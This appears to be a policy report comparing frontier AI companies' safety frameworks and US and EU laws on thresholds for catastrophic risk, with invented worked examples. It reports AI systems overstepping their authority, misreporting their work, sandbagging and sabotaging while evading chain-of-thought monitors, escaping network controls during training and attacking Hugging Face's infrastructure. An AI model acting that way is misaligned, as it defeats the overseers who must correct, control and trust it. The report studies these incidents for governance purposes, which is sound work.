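None of these tests contains a number. Microsoft's is the loosest if read literally, because even a filter that stops one attack in ten reduces harm. Amazon's example is more useful, since a company can test it by hiring people to try to extract the ability. Meta describes the condition the model must end up in, which at least rules out releasing a model just because its risk has fallen.

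OpenAI explains its procedure in the most detail. Staff list the ways a planned release could lead to severe harm, choose safeguards against each, and decide how to measure every safeguard and how well it must perform. They treat malicious users and misalignment as separate problems. For malicious users, they might argue that the model refuses harmful requests, that monitors catch people who get past the refusals, or that only trustworthy customers have access. For misalignment, they might argue that the model reliably follows instructions or lacks the access to do damage.

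The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stricter conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. Staff can wait until they plan a particular release to choose how well the safeguards must perform. By then the company knows roughly what its safeguards can achieve, so a standard it sets at that point constrains it less than one it published a year earlier.

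### Meta's outcome-based levels

In April 2026, Meta replaced its 2025 *Frontier AI Framework*, which it had written to fulfil its promise at Seoul. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described the new document as "more rigorous".

The new version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, still starts from the outcomes that Meta wants to prevent. One is large-scale casualties or serious financial loss from attacks on unknown flaws in popular software. Meta then describes a scenario that could lead to it. In this case, an AI system finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more to find, and does so far more cheaply. Testers check whether the model could contribute substantially to that scenario, and the answer determines its level:

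- **Moderate or lower.** The model could not contribute substantially to any of the scenarios. Meta can release it.
- **High.** Releasing the model could contribute substantially to a scenario. Meta can release it only with safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower.
- **Critical.** Merely continuing to develop the model could contribute substantially to a scenario, or releasing it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate that risk "in the proposed deployment context". Meta needs safeguards to continue development as well.

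The last phrase makes the level depend on how Meta plans to release the model. Suppose a model could uniquely enable an attack. It would be High if Meta kept it on its own servers, where filters and account checks can limit the risk. The same model could be Critical if Meta planned to publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone who downloaded them could remove the filters. This is a sensible way to decide on a release, but Meta also describes its levels as the risk before mitigation, so readers may wrongly take "High" as a measurement of the model alone.

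Meta's response to a Critical rating has softened. Under the old framework, Meta would stop developing a model whose risk it could not mitigate. The new table of levels has the heading "Develop with Mitigations" and lets development continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The accompanying text is stricter, requiring safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta also promises to protect a Critical model against theft only as far as this is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification it does not apply to High models. One would normally expect a company to make fewer allowances for cost as the danger increases.

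### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic once had the firmest rule on going ahead, a promise to pause if safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise, as PC Gamer reported in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic organised the new policy around recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap with its own goals, and Risk Reports. A Risk Report sets out the company's evidence and reasoning about the danger from its models. The policy covers what each report must contain, what Anthropic may redact, and how outside reviewers get access. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Whether Anthropic could continue used to depend on whether its safeguards were adequate, but now the company mainly has to argue in public that they are.

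According to GovAI, Anthropic's main reason was that the level of catastrophic risk depends on every leading developer. If Anthropic stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, it would fall behind, and less responsible companies could take the lead. Anthropic would also lose some of its ability to do safety research. The second reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so could trigger very burdensome safeguards or even a pause.

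Later events give the second reason some support. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which would have been much harder to do if a pause might have followed. But the incentive to avoid such a finding disappears only because less depends on the finding.

The argument about competitors is harder to assess. Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company would achieve little, but every other developer can say the same. If they all do, nobody will pause, however dangerous the models become. The argument is therefore a good reason to seek an agreement or a law rather than expect voluntary policies to stop a dangerous project.

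Critics were at least as concerned about the broken promise as about the new rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, listed the commitments Anthropic had abandoned, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous, and asked to what extent the company had broken its word. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always told him the policy was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements had seemed consistent to him. Another commenter disputed that exception, pointing out that Karnofsky had written a report in favour of if-then commitments.

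Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had pushed for it for about a year and took significant responsibility for the change. He correctly says in his defence that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but this doesn't address the first commenter's objection. If employees presented the pledge as firm, people who relied on it have a complaint even if the new policy is wiser, and they have less reason to rely on the next pledge.

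### GPT-6 Astra: over the threshold and released

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced the August 2026 finding that Astra might be Critical. This meant roughly that the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company should "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected at the time to update the framework before any of its models reached that level of capability.

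OpenAI paused the internal activities on Astra that fell short of its new security controls and let the rest continue with stricter isolation and monitoring. It had already stopped some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work.

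On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in one attack. In a separate expert-led assessment, it took control of a computer through a hardened browser when the browser opened a single file.

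In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. The main figure it published on misuse was that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to get round its refusals, compared with 59 percent for Sol. That is a big improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.915¹⁰). For Sol the figure would be 99.5 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also has classifiers and account monitoring that may catch a persistent attacker. The case for release therefore depends heavily on these other safeguards, for which the announcement gives no comparable figure.

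OpenAI tested for misalignment with traps based on the Hugging Face attack. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and watched whether they would try to break into the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing the task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do this in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original environment, while Astra never did.

Two other findings complicate that result. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI notes that it had instructed the model to hide in most of these cases. Still, monitoring is meant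 to catch what alignment training misses, and on this evidence it became less reliable as the model became more dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute also found, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI's own figures pointed the other way, but the two sets of tests covered different situations, so they may both be right.

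OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got its most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported a warning that the safeguards might block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

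Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, to a few vetted customers and gave it the same Critical rating as Astra. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model had helped to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Filters keep most Astra users from reaching the dangerous ability, while GPT-6 Cyber's customers pay for that ability and are vetted first. Either safeguard could reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but the rating alone doesn't show which one is in place.

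It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own framework. In August it had said only that Astra might be Critical, so the instruction to halt arguably did not apply yet. By September it had strong safeguards. But neither *Path to Astra* nor the safety overview set out a general Critical standard or specified what refusal rate would have been too low. OpenAI announced on the same day that the model had reached the level and that its safeguards were good enough, which left outsiders no time to object to the standard before OpenAI applied it.

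### GPT-6.1 Astra: shelved over its behaviour

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September it said it had shelved the release because the model fell short in internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

The tests covered how the model used its abilities. It sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, and used outside tools when this was unsafe. It was also worse than its predecessor at reporting truthfully what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users about its work.

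The same model was better at finishing complex tasks and, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", where a model gives up before the work is complete. Jain described a difficult balance between persistence and restraint. A model that looks for a way past every obstacle will finish more work, but people put some of those obstacles there deliberately.

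This decision fits the second step of OpenAI's framework best. One argument OpenAI can make for releasing a dangerous model is that it consistently follows instructions, and that argument is weaker if the model exceeds its authority and misreports its actions. No capability threshold accounts for the decision, because GPT-6 Astra had already reached the framework's highest cyber level and gone on sale, and Mint reported that the problem with its successor was not simply greater power.

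This is the best evidence so far that a test of remaining risk can stop a release. OpenAI called off a launch that had been weeks away, shortly before its developer conference. But Jain gave no figure for "the bar" in these reports, and nobody outside the company could have enforced it. OpenAI also planned to find out what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model, so the release may only be delayed.

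A test before release would not have caught some of the year's worst incidents, because they happened during training or evaluation. The model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, and OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access got through a gap in the network controls during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes and the run stopped about two and a half hours later.

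A month earlier, OpenAI had said that it expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert was top-priority, the detection worked but the response took about five times as long as it should have. A company that had estimated its remaining risk from the written procedure would have underestimated it. The incident also shows why the Forum was right to include training in its second kind of threshold.

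### A fixed date or the risk a model adds

Deciding whether the remaining risk is small enough also requires a baseline, because the risk of a cyberattack was never zero. The Frontier Model Forum describes two approaches. A developer can use a fixed standard, such as the level of risk in 2023, or it can look at marginal risk, which is the risk its model adds to what already exists from other tools and other companies' models.

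An invented example shows what each approach gets wrong. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack was 2 percent in 2023, and each new model adds 0.4 percentage points, whichever company releases it. A marginal rule allows any release that adds no more than 0.5 points. A fixed rule allows a release only if the total risk stays within 1 point of the 2023 level. The table shows how each rule would apply if all the earlier models had been released.

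| Release | Yearly chance afterwards | Marginal rule | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.4% | Allowed | Allowed |
| Second | 2.8% | Allowed | Allowed |
| Third | 3.2% | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Tenth | 6.0% | Allowed | Not allowed |

Under the marginal rule, all ten companies stay within the limit even though the danger triples. The Forum calls this "risk creep". The fixed rule would stop it at the third release.

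But the third company may feel unfairly treated, since its model is no more dangerous than the first two. If it obeys the fixed rule and its competitors do not, it gives up its product, and the chance after the other nine releases is 5.6 percent instead of 6.0 percent. The Forum similarly objects that fixed standards could hold back careful developers and be impossible to sustain unless the whole industry or several governments adopt them.

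Good safeguards reduce the conflict. If they cut the increase from each model to 0.1 percentage points, ten releases bring the chance to 3.0 percent, just within the fixed limit. The example also exaggerates how much risk accumulates across releases. An attacker who already has one capable model gains less from a second, which is why developers like to use marginal risk.

Most frameworks that the Forum examined in 2025 leaned towards judging models by marginal risk. Microsoft compared its models with the tools and information available, including models that anyone can download. Amazon asked whether a model gave a material advantage over other public research and tools. Meta looked for outcomes that people could not already achieve, even with other companies' advanced models.

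In the cyber scenarios of its new framework, Meta now compares the cost and time of an attack with what would be possible without advanced AI, so a rival's release no longer makes Meta's own model look harmless. This baseline can still change as ordinary software improves, but it should do so far more slowly than the old one.

Several developers also wrote clauses that let them relax their safeguards if a competitor did. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another company has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must announce the change, judge that it does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other company. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it requires very little if the competitor has almost no safeguards. How far OpenAI can lower its own then depends mostly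 on how it interprets "meaningfully", and several changes that each pass that test could add up to a large increase in risk.

Google's clause was broader. It allowed the company to lower its security levels for a model no more capable than others already widely available, provided that those models had not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks. A year without demonstrated harm would be some evidence of safety for cybercrime, where attacks are frequent and investigators often find out how they happened, but very little for a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

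Anthropic's policy at the time had a fixed 2023 baseline for testing what a model could do, but it too allowed the company to reconsider its safeguards if a competitor passed the same threshold without similar ones. Anthropic promised to remain more cautious than that competitor and to press for regulation. The 2026 rewrite extended this reasoning from particular safeguards to the pause.

These clauses address a real problem, because strict safeguards at one company do little good if attackers can use another company's model. But they also make each company's standard depend partly on its least careful competitor, and the main protection against standards slipping unnoticed is OpenAI's requirement to announce any change. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers promise to be at least as strict as the current industry standard and share enough information, publicly or privately, to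 show that they are. That would stop one company from undercutting the rest, but ten equally careful companies could still produce the result in the last row of the table.

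## Thresholds in law: computing power, revenue, deaths and dollars

Companies rarely commit to a number in their safety frameworks, but legislators use several. California's SB 53 refers to 10^26 computing operations, $500 million in revenue, harm to 50 people and $1 billion in damage. The first two figures are scope thresholds, which determine who has to comply. The other two are magnitudes of harm, which set how large a disaster those developers must plan for or report.

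### Computing power

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, covering "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)*, 2025). New York and Illinois copied California's figure. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also used it in a bill that would make developers submit models above the threshold to the Department of Energy for testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

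Legislators like this measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas it can't test for dangerous abilities until it has a model. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A company that plans to train a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens will need about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so it knows that SB 53 will apply.

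SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's scope definitions every year. The department must consider how early and how easily a developer can tell whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can check.

The threshold may be a poor measure of danger. If the company cut its training text to 16 trillion tokens, it would need only 9.6 × 10^25 operations and would escape the law with a model that was probably almost as capable. The Frontier Model Forum warned that better algorithms can also produce a dangerous model with less computing power. The laws count only the computing power used in training, although a model can often solve harder problems if it gets more time to reason after release.

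EU legislators dealt with this problem by letting the Commission designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The underlying legal test is whether a model matches the most advanced models in capability or has a significant impact on the EU market because of its reach. *Recital 111*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability. California's officials cannot designate models below the state's line, because the number of operations is part of the definition of a frontier model. The state's legislators conceded in SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future, which may require another law.

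Lawmakers will probably have to move the threshold as the technology changes, and California's department can only recommend a change. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, also starts with a threshold of 10^26 operations. It would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower it. If researchers found a way to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, only Congress could bring that model under the act.

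SB 53's computing threshold is also hard to apply to developers who build on somebody else's model. The act counts the original training run together with any later training. If a small company downloaded a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and added 2 × 10^24 of its own, the total would be 1.01 × 10^26, which is above the act's threshold of 10^26, so the result would be a frontier model. But the act defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model, and it is unclear whether somebody else's earlier run counts toward the company's total. If it doesn't, nobody is responsible for the model under the act.

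### Revenue and spending

Most of these laws add a financial test to spare smaller companies. Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. Fines of up to $1 million per violation also apply only to large developers, so the act sets no fine for a smaller developer that fails to report an incident.

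Revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a laboratory can spend billions of investors' dollars on a model before it sells anything. The first version of New York's RAISE Act used a test more closely tied to training. It covered models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The state then adopted California's definition.

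Obernolte and Trahan changed their threshold in the opposite direction. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that their June 2026 draft applied to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the bill they introduced in July, a company is a large developer if, over three years combined, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, which would also have to hire a licensed outside assessor, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

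Anthropic proposed a third version in June 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's framework for federal law would cover a developer of very large models if it has more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The table applies the three tests to invented companies that have trained a large enough model and have had the same finances for three years.

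| Company | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no revenue that spends $2 billion a year on AI research | Not large | Not large | Covered |
| Retailer with $40 billion in yearly revenue, none of it from AI, that spends $200 million a year on AI research | Large | Not large | Not covered |
| Chatbot company that earns $600 million a year from AI and spends $800 million a year on AI research | Large | Large | Covered |

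The laboratory may well have the most dangerous model of the three, but only Anthropic's test would cover it. The FRONTIER Act counts spending, but a company must also meet the revenue test, so a laboratory that sells nothing does not meet the act's threshold however much it spends. It would still have the basic duties of a frontier developer under the act.

### How the laws define a catastrophe

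The next table compares the harms that each law or bill covers. The New York entry uses the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois entry uses an engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the final act's definition is "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. Anthropic's draft bill is private, but Baker Botts and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describe its main terms.

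| Law or bill | Size of harm | Do injuries count? | Single incident? | Link to the model | Likelihood | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Yes, if serious | Yes | The developer's work on the model "materially" contributes | "Foreseeable and material" | Assessment and disclosure; a report within 15 days if the harm occurs |
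| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same | Yes, if serious | Yes | Same | Same | The same duties, with a report within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Yes, if serious | Yes | Same | Same | The same duties, with a report within 72 hours and yearly outside audits |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | One death; or serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Yes, if serious | Yes | Leads to the harm directly or indirectly | None, because the harm has happened | A report to the AI Office without undue delay |
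| FRONTIER Act | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Yes, if serious | Yes | The developer's work on the model "materially" contributes | "Foreseeable and material"; for a suspension, also "present or impending" | Assessment, audits and a report within 72 hours; the Commerce Secretary may suspend the model |
| Anthropic's draft | Same | Yes, if serious | Press reports do not specify | The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control | Foreseeable and imminent | Commerce may ask a federal judge to halt the model |

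None of the American definitions includes a probability. A developer and a prosecutor could disagree about whether a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a disaster is material, and SB 53 would not settle the dispute. These figures are therefore not risk thresholds, because they set only how bad the harm must be, and the definitions describe its likelihood in words.

The American texts also limit how the harm may come about. Under SB 53, the harm counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The statute requires both a large enough harm and one of these three routes, although Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the size of the harm alongside the routes, as if any of the four were enough. If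 a criminal directs a model through every step of a cyberattack, the attack seems to fall outside the definition, however many people die. The FRONTIER Act closes much of this gap by adding help with cyber weapons.

The phrase "single incident" excludes harm that builds up gradually across separate incidents. If 100 fraudsters each used a model to steal $15 million, the total loss would be $1.5 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. SB 53 does not define "incident", so if a group of AI agents attacked 200 hospitals over a weekend, lawyers could argue about whether that was one incident or 200.

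A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Share prices can move by far more than $1 billion for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value after its chief executive resigned in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Under SB 53, a developer need not count the risk from information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing to a competitor's, as it could under a marginal-risk rule that counts rival models. The FRONTIER Act keeps this exclusion but replaces "expert-level" help with weapons by help "that is not publicly available". A developer could argue that help from a rival's public chatbot is publicly available, so similar help from its own model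 doesn't count.

### Assessing, reporting and halting

In its least demanding use, the 50-person figure determines which risks companies must assess. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards they apply, and how they review both before release. Developers choose their own thresholds, but they must then follow their own frameworks and can be fined if they don't. The FRONTIER Act calls the same thresholds "risk thresholds", but the usual term is capability thresholds, since they concern whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk".

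Even this modest use can change what a company has to consider. A cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage would be well above California's threshold but far below the hundreds of billions at which financial harm counts as severe under OpenAI's framework.

Where a death or dollar threshold triggers a report, the harm must already have happened. California, New York and Illinois also require reports of some smaller events, such as a single death or bodily injury when somebody steals a frontier model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. The FRONTIER Act would require a report of any theft of weights or loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. The table compares when each definition would require a report.

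| Event | State laws | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model escapes its developer's control and causes no harm | Only if it deceived the developer in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| A model escapes its developer's control and one person dies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A criminal directs a model through a cyberattack on hospitals and 60 people die | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if the model gave help with a cyber weapon that was not publicly available |
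| A model gives expert help with a nerve agent and 60 people are seriously injured | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the help was not publicly available |

Regulators most need to hear about events like the one in the first row, because they can still prevent the next one. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by a leading AI company had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths by November 2026, so the harm figures would not have required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI might have had to report the attack under the state definitions if the agents had deceived the company seriously enough, and it would probably have had to report it under the FRONTIER Act as a loss of control.

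New York's harm figures originally had a much bigger role. The version legislators passed in 2025 prohibited a developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The amended act lowered the casualty threshold to more than 50 people but dropped the prohibition, so it gives the state less control over releases despite the lower number.

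Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable on a fresh finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

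The Secretary's power to suspend models depends heavily on the word "imminent", which the act defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk can be present today even if the catastrophe is years away, so a literal reading could let the Secretary suspend almost any model that meets the basic definition of catastrophic risk. A court might instead require the harm to be close. Legislators could avoid this dispute by specifying whether the risk or the harm must be imminent.

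Anthropic's draft uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion but gives the decision to a judge. Commerce would have to ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The draft also leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. CNA reports that the government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, so the company had a direct interest in limiting this power. Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from a mistaken or politically motivated order, but it could delay action in an emergency. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

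Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI and supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that officials should be able to make companies fix gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. A very large developer's outside assessor would report such gaps to Commerce and recommend corrections. But officials could not suspend a model until the risk qualified as imminent.

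The assessor would judge the company against a separate acceptance criterion, which requires enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Probability appears nowhere else in the act's definitions, and here it can work in the developer's favour. For example, a hypothetical model brings its users $50 billion in benefits a year and has a 10 percent yearly chance of causing a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion in property. The expected damage is $200 million a year, so the benefits are 250 times as large. The safeguards would pass even though such an attack would be expected about once a decade. A company could not use this argument under the EU Code, which makes no exception for benefits. The act gives no rule for weighing deaths against benefits.

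### The laws and bills in December 2026

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the only one of the three state laws already in force. New York will begin to enforce its act in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though in the engrossed version the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor began a year later.

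Congress has been slower. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. In September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and he hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December, Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models. The July version would override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's version would override only state laws less strict than its own, so a state might be able to keep a lower harm threshold than the federal one.

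Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so the FRONTIER Act will probably have to be reintroduced. Anthropic's proposal was still an early, private draft when Baker Botts described it on 5 November. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has not become law. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were revising an older AI safety bill in September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Draft versions would make companies legally responsible for mitigating the harms of their models.

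### The case for fixed figures

Fixed figures let companies know in advance what the law requires. In a statement from his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road." California's legislators wanted "standardized, and objective reporting" because not every developer was disclosing enough. If each company defined catastrophe for itself, one might leave out any harm that killed fewer than several thousand people and still claim to have assessed its catastrophic risks. Because the three states use the same definition, a developer can also do one assessment for all of them.

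Figures also make a law easier to enforce. An attorney general can prove a company's revenue from its accounts and, with access to the training records, estimate how much computing power it used. Harm is harder to prove. A court can count 51 victims after a disaster, but before one it would have to decide whether the risk was "foreseeable and material" and whether the model would "materially contribute", and the figures don't settle either question.

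Critics can object that the figures are arbitrary. An earlier version of SB 53 set the line at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators later lowered that to 50 but kept the $1 billion. The findings at the start of the final act do not explain either figure. California's yearly review covers computing power and revenue but not the size of a catastrophe, and the FRONTIER Act also provides for updates only to its scope thresholds. At 3 percent inflation, $1 billion will buy in ten years what about $744 million buys today, so the law will gradually cover smaller disasters without anyone deciding that it should.

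How much the exact number of deaths matters depends on what the law uses it for. An engineered pandemic would kill far more than 100 people, so a company planning for one has to assess it under either version of SB 53. The number matters more for reporting, because regulators could learn as much from an attack that killed 45 people as from one that killed 55, but only the second would pass a threshold of 50. It matters least when a government wants to halt a model, because nobody can predict whether a future attack would kill 40 people or 60. The lawyers would mostly argue about how likely and how imminent the attack was.

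## Can a capability level be translated into expected harm?

To derive a capability threshold from a limit on risk, a company needs to estimate how much harm a model with a given ability would cause in an average year. If nobody can estimate that, the threshold is based on someone's judgement that the ability is dangerous.

### An example from cybercrime

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 100 criminal groups attack companies, and a new AI model then helps them work faster and break in more often.

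| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Successful attacks per year | 20 | 45 |
| Damage per successful attack | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $225 million |

Attempts and the success rate each rise by half, so expected damage more than doubles (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25). Tests of the model's hacking ability mainly help estimate one of the four factors, the success rate.

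Now suppose that each of the four factor estimates could be three times too high or too low. If all four are wrong in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 3⁴ = 81, so the true figure could be as low as $2.8 million or as high as $18 billion. If the errors are independent, some will usually cancel out. On a logarithmic scale, four independent errors of equal size combine to √4 = 2 times a single one, which gives a factor of 3² = 9 and a range of $25 million to about $2 billion.

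*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concluded that most current risk models assume their factors are independent, although this is rarely justified. Checking the assumption gets harder as a risk model adds factors, since five factors form 10 pairs and ten form 45. In the example, easier attacks would probably attract more criminals, so an analyst who underestimated how much the AI model helps might underestimate both the success rate and the number of groups. Other errors could offset each other. For example, groups that attack richer companies may do more damage each time but succeed less often.

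The ratio between the two columns is more reliable than the totals. If there are really 300 groups, expected damage is $300 million without the model and $675 million with it, which is still 2.25 times as much. An analyst could therefore be fairly confident that the model more than doubles expected damage without knowing whether it adds $125 million or $375 million. The analyst could use the ratio to compare two models, but not to check whether either one exceeds a limit in dollars.

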